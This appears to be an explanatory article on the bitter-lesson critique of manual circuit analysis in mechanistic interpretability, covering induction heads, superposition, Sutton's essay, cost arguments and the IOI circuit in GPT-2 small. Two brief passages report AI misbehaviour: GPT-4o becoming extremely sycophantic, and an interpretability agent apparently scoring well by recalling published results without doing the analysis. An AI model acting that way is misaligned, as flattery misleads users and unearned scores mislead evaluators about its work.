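# The bitter-lesson critique of manual circuit analysis in mechanistic interpretability

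## Background: neural network circuits and Sutton's bitter lesson

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. It is needed because a network's developers choose only its architecture and training procedure, whereas programmers write ordinary software line by line. Training then sets the weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine what the network does. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

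Much of the field's early work was manual circuit analysis. A researcher picks one behaviour of a network, then designs and interprets experiments one at a time until the researcher can explain which parts produce that behaviour and how. The bitter-lesson critique is an objection to this method, named after *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on the history of AI by the computer scientist Rich Sutton.

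### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be a few hundred long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them:

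vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

The attention output comes from attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with the keys at the same position and earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value the head copies to the query's position. Separate sets of weights determine where a head copies from and what it copies.

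The output of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) comes from neurons that process each position separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by the result, to the stream. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of the small models they analyzed, and reported much less success in understanding MLPs.

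Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input, change with every input.

### Features and circuits

A table of activations is hard for people to interpret, so researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes many features in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its neurons respond to curves at a particular angle, and others respond to dog heads or cars.

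Olah and colleagues treated features as directions in activation space, which are fixed combinations of the neurons in a layer, so a feature can span several neurons. In a layer of three neurons, for example, one direction is two parts of the first neuron and one part of the third. The strength of the feature on a given input is how far the activations extend in that direction. Most later work also treats features as directions, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation that fails in some known cases.

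A circuit is a set of network parts and the connections between them that together carry out a particular behaviour. A simple example is the car detector in InceptionV1, which combines earlier features for windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Olah and colleagues studied the curve detectors more closely and found that each one adds up signals from cruder curve detectors at every point along the curve and subtracts signals from curves that run the opposite way. They then built a replacement with all its weights set by hand to follow that description, and it behaved much like the original. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since a wrong account of the weights would be unlikely to produce a working detector. The evidence was also slow to get, and the group reported having spent thousands of hours on individual neurons.

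### A worked example: the induction head

Elhage and colleagues compare reverse-engineering a neural network to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Their best-known result is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. They found it in two-layer transformers without MLPs.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", where the induction head raises the score of "sat" as the next token. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position information about the token before it, so the position of "sat" includes the information that it follows "cat". In a later layer, at the second "cat", the induction head forms a query that matches positions preceded by "cat". The query matches the position of "sat", and the head copies "sat" forward.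 Once "sat" has appeared in the new sentence, the same steps yield "on", then "the", then "mat".

If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the circuit predicts B after the next A, whatever words A and B stand for. The induction head uses the previous-token head's output, so it must be in a later layer, which is why models with a single layer have no induction heads.

To test the account, Elhage and colleagues gave their model a string of random tokens and then repeated it. The heads still attended to the right places, even though knowledge of English is no help with such a string. Researchers now use a similar test to find induction heads in larger models, where the weights are harder to analyse directly. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, so even this simple job involves a group of heads.

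Removing components from a model provides evidence about what causes its behavior. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then performed at chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did far worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it presumably contributes. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did little or no harm.

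Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including ones that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, produce most of a model's ability to predict better as its context grows. In the 34 transformers they studied, the heads formed during the same short period early in training when that ability appeared. They described their evidence as causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones. Later analyses, which Barez and colleagues review, describe induction heads as parts of wider circuits of features spread over several layers. The two-head account is therefore only a partial explanation of large models, though it explains small ones well.

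### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposition (breaking the network into parts), description (proposing what each part does) and validation (testing the proposal). Decomposition took almost no effort for the induction head, because the architecture already separates one head from another and these particular heads do a recognisable job. Neurons are often less natural parts than these heads, though they look equally natural.

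One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a visual quality common to all three and found none; the neuron responds separately to whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make circuits harder to analyze, partly because the possible connections multiply. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately. The problem is worse in language models, where neurons that match one clean feature seem to be rare, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

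According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons. An early hint came from InceptionV1, where the layer after the car detector has no neuron that detects only cars. The car feature is instead spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish the two as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture.

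Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. Each one squeezes a list of feature values into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to recover the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, and W is the matrix that compresses it. The transpose Wᵀ maps the compressed numbers back to feature values, and b is an adjustable offset. Suppose there are three features, A, B and C, and only two numbers to hold them. If the features' directions must all be at right angles to each other, only two fit, and the network loses the third feature. The three directions can instead be set 120 degrees apart, so that they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each feature then occupies two thirds of a dimension by the measure that Elhage and colleagues use. In the arithmetic below, the two stored numbers act as neurons,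 the offset is zero, and each active feature has strength 1.

| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Values recovered (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. It also produces a false reading of −0.5 for each of the other two, but ReLU turns negative readings into zero. Errors occur when features are active together. If A and B are both active, each is recovered at half strength, and if all three are active, they cancel out. These errors matter less when features are rarer. If each feature is active on one input in twenty, independently of the others, two or more are active together on fewer than one input in a hundred, and the errors do less harm than losing a feature altogether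 would. When features were common, the trained networks kept the most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest, and as features became rarer, the networks represented more of them. Networks without the ReLU never added these extra features, because nothing removed the false readings.

Reading one neuron at a time fails even in this small example, because neuron 1 responds to all three features. A value of 0.5 on it could mean A and B at full strength or A alone at half strength, and a researcher needs the value of neuron 2 to distinguish the two cases. Choosing different axes would not help, since two axes cannot line up with three directions. To read the features, a researcher has to know their directions, and in a real network nobody knows these in advance.

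Real networks also have far more room for sharing. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives a similar result for features that a network must both store and read back, provided that few are active at once. Many neurons respond even when an input has only a handful of active features. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), this makes it effectively impossible to pair particular neurons with particular features.

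The toy networks settle that superposition can happen. In large language models it remains a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can have other causes.

### Sutton's essay

Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In his essay, he looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. The reason is that the cost of a unit of computation has kept falling exponentially. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, in which case the main way to improve a system is to build in human knowledge of the problem. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it do better.

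Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, examining enormous numbers of possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had worked on methods that drew on human understanding of the game. Sutton recalls that they took the result badly and objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people play. The same happened in Go some twenty years later. Researchers first tried to avoid search by using human knowledge and the special features of the game, but this work proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale. Go programs also learned to estimate how good a position was by playing against themselves, and learning mattered more in Go than it had in the 1997 chess match.

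In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, a statistical method that used much more computation. Deep learning later used even less built-in knowledge, along with very large training sets. Early computer vision programs searched for edges, "generalized cylinders" or hand-designed image descriptors known as SIFT features. Modern networks use none of these and perform much better.

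Sutton draws a common pattern from these histories. Researchers try to build knowledge into their systems, which helps in the short term and is satisfying to do. Later this approach levels off and even holds back progress, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning. Sutton concedes that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but argues that in practice they do. Time spent on one is unavailable for the other, people become committed to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale. The lesson is "bitter" because the approach researchers preferred loses.

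Sutton generalises from four cases, which he describes briefly and without figures. Their strength is that each field had a clear measure of success, such as games won or words recognised, which left little room to dispute which methods worked better. The vision case fits the argument less well than the others. By Sutton's own account, modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and certain built-in invariances. Both reflect human insight about images, though of a very general kind.

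Sutton's second, more sweeping claim is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argues that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them, such as simple accounts of space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, which belong to an endlessly complex outside world. He thinks designers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. He wants AI agents that can make discoveries as people do, rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered.

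Sutton offers no separate evidence for this claim. His four histories show that hand-built descriptions of domains such as chess and speech performed worse than methods based on search and learning, which is a weaker result than showing that a mind's contents have no simple description. He writes only about what designers should put into a system before it learns, and does not discuss how to study the system afterwards.

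## The argument that analysis by hand cannot keep pace with model size

The bitter-lesson critique extends Sutton's argument from building AI systems to studying them. On this view, a researcher who traces circuits one at a time is in the same position as the programmers who wrote their knowledge of chess into a program by hand. The argument runs as follows:

1. Explaining a circuit by hand costs skilled human time.
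2. The number and complexity of a network's mechanisms grow with its size.
3. Methods that improve with computation eventually overtake methods that do not.
4. Researchers should therefore move their effort to methods that improve with computation.

In the AI safety textbook chapter *Automating and Scaling Interpretability*, CeSIA calls manual inspection infeasible for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt cites the bitter lesson in arguing for models that learn to describe activations in words.

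### Testing the premises

There is good evidence that manual analysis is slow and laborious. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, describe human expertise as a bottleneck, because earlier circuit analyses took a lot of time and usually several researchers. The six analyses they collected cover circuits of 8 to 64 attention heads, and the largest model among them has 7 billion parameters. A single study of Chinchilla, a model ten times that size, took months. Testing an explanation takes further work, and Sharkey and colleagues attribute the field's poor record of validating its hypotheses to the time and mental effort required.

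People need not always do this work. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the parts of a known circuit. For each part, the agent proposed several hypotheses, chose experiments and read the results, repeating these steps until it settled on an explanation. It averaged about 14 calls to its experimental tools per part. Its explanations were competitive with those of human experts but did not consistently match them. If agents can do this work well, circuit analysis becomes a method that improves with computation. The amount of labour that manual analysis requires is therefore an objection to relying on people, and it leaves open whether circuits are a good form of explanation.

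The claim that mechanisms multiply with size is plausible but rests on indirect evidence, since nobody has counted the mechanisms in a large model. Larger models have more knowledge and abilities, and something inside them must account for the difference. It is less clear whether each mechanism also becomes harder to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* compared nine image models in experiments on human perception and found no effect of scale on interpretability. By contrast, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) studied models with a built-in module of human-readable concepts and found that all four of its interpretability measures improved across a thousandfold range of training compute. Larger models therefore need not be harder to interpret, but this result comes from models designed to be interpretable.

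Mechanisms may also recur from one model to the next, as induction heads do. Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table" of features that researchers could catalogue once and look up in every new model. If features and circuits do not recur, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) likewise argues that near-universal circuits would make the field much more tractable. Recurrence would save work between models of similar size, but it would help less as models grow, because a catalogue from a small model covers only what the larger one shares with it.

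The premise that computation eventually outperforms human knowledge rests on Sutton's historical accounts, and even language models are a disputed example. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, quotes Sutton as saying in September 2025 that whether they are a case of the bitter lesson is an interesting question. He said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge.

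An interpretability method can use a lot of computation and still scale poorly. One example is training cross-layer transcoders, sparse networks that imitate what a model's layers compute. Barez and colleagues note that this can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters, and they consider it intractable for the largest models. The bottleneck is then computation instead of human time. Falling computing prices will help, but the models under study are also growing.

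Even if all the premises hold, some manual work would still be worth doing. Barez and colleagues propose testing automated methods on mechanisms whose explanation is already known, for example from human analysis. A few dozen carefully explained circuits could serve that purpose, even if they covered only a small part of any model.

### A cost calculation with invented numbers

The figures below are invented and illustrate only how researcher time and computing costs grow. Suppose a small model has 10,000 mechanisms, and the number rises in proportion to the model's parameters. Explaining one mechanism by hand takes a researcher 40 of the year's 200 working days. An automated method uses $10 of computation per mechanism, and a researcher needs one day to check one of its explanations.

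| | Small model | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Explaining all of them by hand (researcher-years) | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Explaining all of them automatically (computing cost) | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Checking 5% of the automated explanations (researcher-years) | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |
| Checking a random 1,000 of them (researcher-years) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

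The computing bill grows as fast as the bill for researchers' time, but the price of computation falls over time. If it halves every two years, the $10 million job will cost $1 million in less than seven years. Researchers' time does not get cheaper in this way, so Sutton's argument favours the automated method.

Automation does not eliminate human work, though. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a fixed share of automated explanations and give 5% as an example. In the table, this takes 800 times less human work than explaining everything by hand, but the work still grows tenfold whenever the model does. Reviewing a fixed number of explanations would stop this growth, and a random sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about three percentage points, regardless of the total. But if one mechanism in a million is dangerous and the automated method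 has misdescribed it, the sample has only a 0.1% chance of including it.

The result depends on assumptions about how fast the number of mechanisms grows with model size and how much of the model researchers want to explain. If the number of mechanisms rose only with the square root of the parameter count, the largest model would need 20,000 researcher-years of manual work instead of 200,000, which is still far out of reach. The second assumption, that researchers want to explain everything, matters more. Someone who asks why a model gives one particular kind of answer needs to study only the circuits involved, and can ignore other mechanisms unless they interact with those circuits. The critique is therefore much stronger against a complete manual account of a model than against manual work on a few chosen behaviours.

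### Three claims under one name

People invoke the bitter lesson for three different claims about interpretability:

- Researchers should automate interpretability.
- Interpretability will not lead to better models.
- No simple, human-readable description of a large model exists.

This argument supports only the claim about automation, which is compatible with the goals of interpretability. That claim assumes that a network contains something worth explaining and concerns only who or what should find it. The other two claims would make most of the field's work pointless, however little effort it took.

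### Whether interpretability can improve models

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), a Stanford researcher who works on language and AI, answers the objection that interpretability will not lead to better models. As he describes the objection, ideas from interpretability lead to highly customised systems built on human knowledge, and simple systems that are large enough will beat them. He denies that these ideas have to lead to customised systems of this kind.

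Potts's example is positional encoding, the information that tells a transformer where each token stands in the text. Early transformers used absolute encodings, which mark each position with its own pattern. Researchers studied how transformers worked and what they had learned, identified the limits of these encodings, and found schemes that scaled better and did not require anyone to write knowledge of language into the model. The new schemes helped make today's very long inputs possible, and Potts argues that simply scaling up the old ones would not have.

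This is a good answer to the claim that analysis never helps scaling. It offers less support for manual circuit analysis, because Potts counts the work as interpretability only "in a broad sense", and it did not require tracing a circuit. In a more relevant example, he credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, an alternative to transformers. Potts also acknowledges where the evidence is missing. He notes that when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people detected the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, they did not use circuit analysis.

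Thomas McGrath of Goodfire, an interpretability company, goes further than Potts and argues that the bitter lesson supports interpretability. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath (2026) proposes "intentional design", which means using interpretability during training to control what a model learns from each example.

McGrath illustrates this with a model that trains on arithmetic answers written in pirate speech, and so learns both to do arithmetic better and to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, he uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The SAE shows which features a training step would strengthen, and automatically written labels describe those features. A person, or a language model following written principles, could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate speech.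 Deleting the pirate directions from the update fails because the model learns pirate speech another way. McGrath says that other algorithms avoid this problem by not working against the training process.

McGrath argues that this puts Goodfire "on the right side of the Bitter Lesson". He says Goodfire is spending more computation on backpropagation, the general procedure that works out how each weight should change, rather than writing rules into the network. This is accurate in that people choose the goal and training still finds the weights, but it doesn't establish that the method works well at scale. McGrath expects a "dramatically better return" on computation, but presents this as a forecast, and his company has a commercial interest in it. He also acknowledges that current techniques mostly shape simple behaviours, and that the meaning of a model's parts can drift during training,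 making the tools out of date. Intentional design also relies on automated labels and learned features, so its success would support interpretability in general but not analysis by hand.

### Whether a simple description exists

The claim that no simple description exists is close to Sutton's view that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex. Hendrycks and Hiscott make the fullest case for this claim in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare AI models to other complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, non-linear connections. Meteorologists and most psychologists study larger patterns in such systems instead of following every molecule or neuron, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should do the same.

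They also make an argument about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, whereas a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph at a time. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. They cite a similar point from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in a 2018 interview that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians, the problem would have been solved long ago.

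This argument is a good objection to explaining an entire model in one paragraph. It does not rule out a very long description that people consult in parts, just as programmers understand sections of a program too large for any of them to hold in mind. It also does not rule out short explanations of single behaviours. The account of the induction head, for example, fits in a paragraph and correctly predicted what the head would do with random tokens.

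Potts answers the general pessimism by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed and built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. Potts adds that biologists have not given up. Researchers can record every activation in a network and repeat every experiment exactly, but this full access does not guarantee that the network has a short description.

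Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases is harder to answer. A simplified account of a large model drops the exceptions, but much of the model's complexity exists to handle them, and safety problems often arise in those cases. Barez and colleagues agree that translating a network into concepts people can follow always loses information. They add that nobody knows how much, because measuring the loss would require understanding the original network.

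If this objection holds, it counts against learned features as much as against circuits traced by hand. An SAE can produce millions of labelled features, but each label is still a short human description that may leave out the exceptions, and more computation will not help if no simple account exists. The objection is therefore no reason to replace manual circuits with SAEs, and Hendrycks and Hiscott do not use it that way, since they reject both. They favour representation engineering, a method they have worked on themselves, which finds and adjusts broad patterns of activity for properties such as honesty. That method also depends on human-readable concepts, though coarser ones, so even they do not regard large models as wholly beyond description.

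### The 2023 debate about how much an explanation must cover

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) had already expressed the worry about lost exceptions in numerical terms, discussing how to measure the share of a model's performance that an explanation accounts for. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, both AI safety researchers, were sceptical of reverse engineering, while Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, defended it.

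Their measure uses the model's loss, which is the size of its errors in predicting the next token:

share explained = (L₀ − Lₑ) / (L₀ − L)

L is the loss of the intact model. L₀ is the loss when researchers replace one part's output with its average value, which removes the information the output carries. Lₑ is the loss when they replace that output with what the explanation predicts. For example, if L were 3.00, L₀ were 3.10 and Lₑ were 3.05, the explanation would account for half of the part's contribution.

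Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, that performs copy suppression. When the model is about to repeat a token that has already appeared, the head lowers that token's score. This explanation accounted for 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version accounted for 30 to 40%. Induction heads clearly do induction, but the participants estimated that a strict rule of repeating earlier text would account for only 10 to 20% of their effect.

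The sceptics argued that even an explanation covering a high percentage of a whole model's performance can mislead. Much of a model's score comes from easy predictions, such as basic grammar, which weak models also get right. They roughly estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. It could therefore leave out everything that made GPT-4 more capable, and potentially more dangerous. Nanda called this compelling but replied that the difference between the models probably lies in a few crucial places rather than spread evenly. He also suspected that swapping in an explanation disturbs the rest of the model, which would make good explanations look worse than they are.

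The estimate was a quick one, and the debate ended without agreement. Nanda had once hoped for full reverse engineering, but by July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, he saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. The sceptics' demand for high coverage is a stronger objection to full reverse engineering than to this more modest aim. It applies equally to machine-generated explanations, because the formula does not depend on how an explanation was produced.

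In a comment on the debate, Lucius Bushnaq raised a different problem for learned features, using the example of a model that draws animals from fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. An SAE might find separate features for giraffes and elephants, even though the drawing layers use only the fifty numbers. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that language models are different because they handle many kinds of tasks, roughly one at a time, so features that are rarely active suit them better. The example still shows how a method that scales easily could produce readable features that the model does not use.

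### The missing objective

The aim in computer chess was to win games, so researchers' complaint that brute force was not how people play did not matter. An interpretability researcher might similarly object that an automated method predicts a model's behaviour without helping anyone understand it. This objection could be decisive, because understanding may be the aim of interpretability, although researchers disagree about whether a human has to understand the explanation.

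The main weakness in the analogy with Sutton's cases is that search and learning need a score to optimize, and interpretability has no agreed score for understanding. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how accurately they reconstruct activations and how few features they use, but judge circuit-finding methods by measures such as coverage and faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the full model computes. Progress on one measure is hard to compare with progress on another.

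Faithfulness is the obvious candidate for a common score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that faithfulness to them is well defined. If they are right, search has a correct answer to find. But a complete copy of the network is perfectly faithful and explains nothing, so a useful score must also reward simplicity, and someone has to decide how much faithfulness to give up for it.

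*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the choice of what to explain, and which explanations to consider, as part of the problem. Once researchers have made that choice, finding the best explanation is an objective statistical task. But the right choice depends on the purpose, and researchers can choose in a way that makes a favourite explanation win, whereas chess players could not choose what counted as checkmate.

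Agreement with human experts is another possible score, but Haklay and colleagues show why it is unreliable. Their agent disagreed with a published account that called one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, a previous-token head. In a wider test on 150 texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The agent could also score well without doing the analysis, since it appeared to remember at least one of the published results. Even careful explanations of very small networks can change. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers explained networks that had learned group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining two elements. A second team judged the explanation incomplete and proposed another, and a third team then found both incomplete.

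Where a clear score does exist, computation can be used to improve interpretability methods. *Pando* (2026) describes a benchmark for agents that analyse models, including models that give no explanation of their decisions or a false one. The paper also reports an experiment in which a coding agent was asked to improve an interpretability agent, with no guidance on methods. The coding agent tried 78 versions over about 25 hours, for roughly $600. The best version reached 82.7% accuracy on the main task, compared with 80.7% for the strongest existing method in the comparison. That gain is within the margin of error, so the experiment is better evidence that the process can be automated than that it produces large advances.

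McGrath thinks intentional design can supply the missing score for the whole field. Researchers would measure how well their tools make training produce the results they want, and try to improve that. Sharkey and colleagues set a similar standard, but also require the tools to beat other ways of reaching the same goal. Such tests would bring interpretability much closer to Sutton's cases. They would also change the field's goal, because a tool could pass them while its users understood very little about the model. Scoring explanations directly carries a different risk. Barez and colleagues warn that if automated interpretability helps improve the models that later carry it out, the scores could keep rising without any real gain in understanding.

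## Circuits found by hand in GPT-2 small and Chinchilla

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) used manual circuit analysis to explain how GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, identifies who receives something in a sentence. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) then applied similar techniques to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Both models are long out of date, and researchers have since re-examined both papers' explanations.

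### The task and its contrast prompts

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They mainly measured the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

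A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. To see which parts of the network do this, the researchers also needed sentences where this method can't work. They kept each template but used three different names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so nothing indicates whether the answer is Anna or Peter.

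### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching uses such a pair of prompts to test whether one part of a network matters for an answer:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the contrast prompt and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but replace one head's output with the output saved in step 2. Let the later layers compute as usual.
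4. Compare the new logit difference with the one from step 1, and average the change over many pairs.

A large fall means that the head carried information the model needed, while a rise means that it reduced the model's support for the correct answer. To test whether a part is enough to restore the answer, researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting activations from a prompt that contains the relevant information into one that lacks it.

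Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, including any effect through later heads. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which changes only what a chosen receiver gets from the head and holds the other heads at their original outputs. This let them trace the circuit backwards from the answer, one link at a time.

### From the answer back to the repeated name

The researchers began with heads that directly affect the scores at the last token. Three heads, the name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its score. To check that these heads copy names in general, they applied each head's copying weights to the representation of a name. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

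The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to Mary instead of John. Path patching into their queries revealed four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject), which read from the second "John" and turn the name movers away from that name. They pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals with sentences in which one was correct and the other was reversed or unrelated. The results roughly fitted a simple sum:

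logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when it refers to an unrelated name. The position signal matters more, since reversing it alone made the model favour John.

Going back another step, the researchers found the heads that detect the repetition. The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

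| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that the token before it is "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
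| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the scores of the names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly copy names if the name movers stop working |

The induction heads have an unexpected job here. Instead of predicting the next token, they supply information about position.

The backup heads were also a surprise. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss. They guessed that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a different explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They varied a signal's strength from normal through zero to reversed. Seven of the ten IOI heads they could test this way responded linearly, opposing the signal in proportion to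 its strength. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, so such a head can compensate without switching on when another fails. On either explanation, disabling one head at a time can make an important head look dispensable.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. To disable a head in these tests, they replaced its output with its average output over the contrast prompts, which removes information about the particular names but keeps information about grammar.

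To test faithfulness, the researchers disabled every head outside the circuit and measured the logit difference again. It came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. The MLPs stayed on throughout, so this result can't be credited to the circuit's 26 heads alone. When the researchers disabled every MLP after the first layer, the full model gave the wrong name the higher logit, and they did not explain what those MLPs contribute.

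A circuit can also be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, each of which can produce the answer alone. A researcher who finds one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit C and the full model M:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

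F is the average logit difference, and the gap in F between the circuit and the full model should be small whichever set of heads K is removed from both. The gap was small when the researchers chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But a search that added heads to K one by one to widen the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test. The sets this search found mixed heads from several classes, which gave little indication of what the circuit was missing.

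Minimality requires every head in the circuit to make a difference, at least once some others are removed. All 26 heads changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, though the two weakest raised it only from 0.41 to 0.45.

The explanation also led to a successful prediction: if the model discards repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something, and the model then wrongly ranked John above Mary 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead left the error rate at 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, although the researchers concede that people could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

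### Later tests of the IOI circuit

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reported that the faithfulness score depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues measured 96% faithfulness for the IOI circuit when they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, but 64% when they used outputs from individual contrast sentences. Raising the faithfulness target can make a circuit far larger. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an algorithm needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness on IOI and 16,000 to reach 95%.

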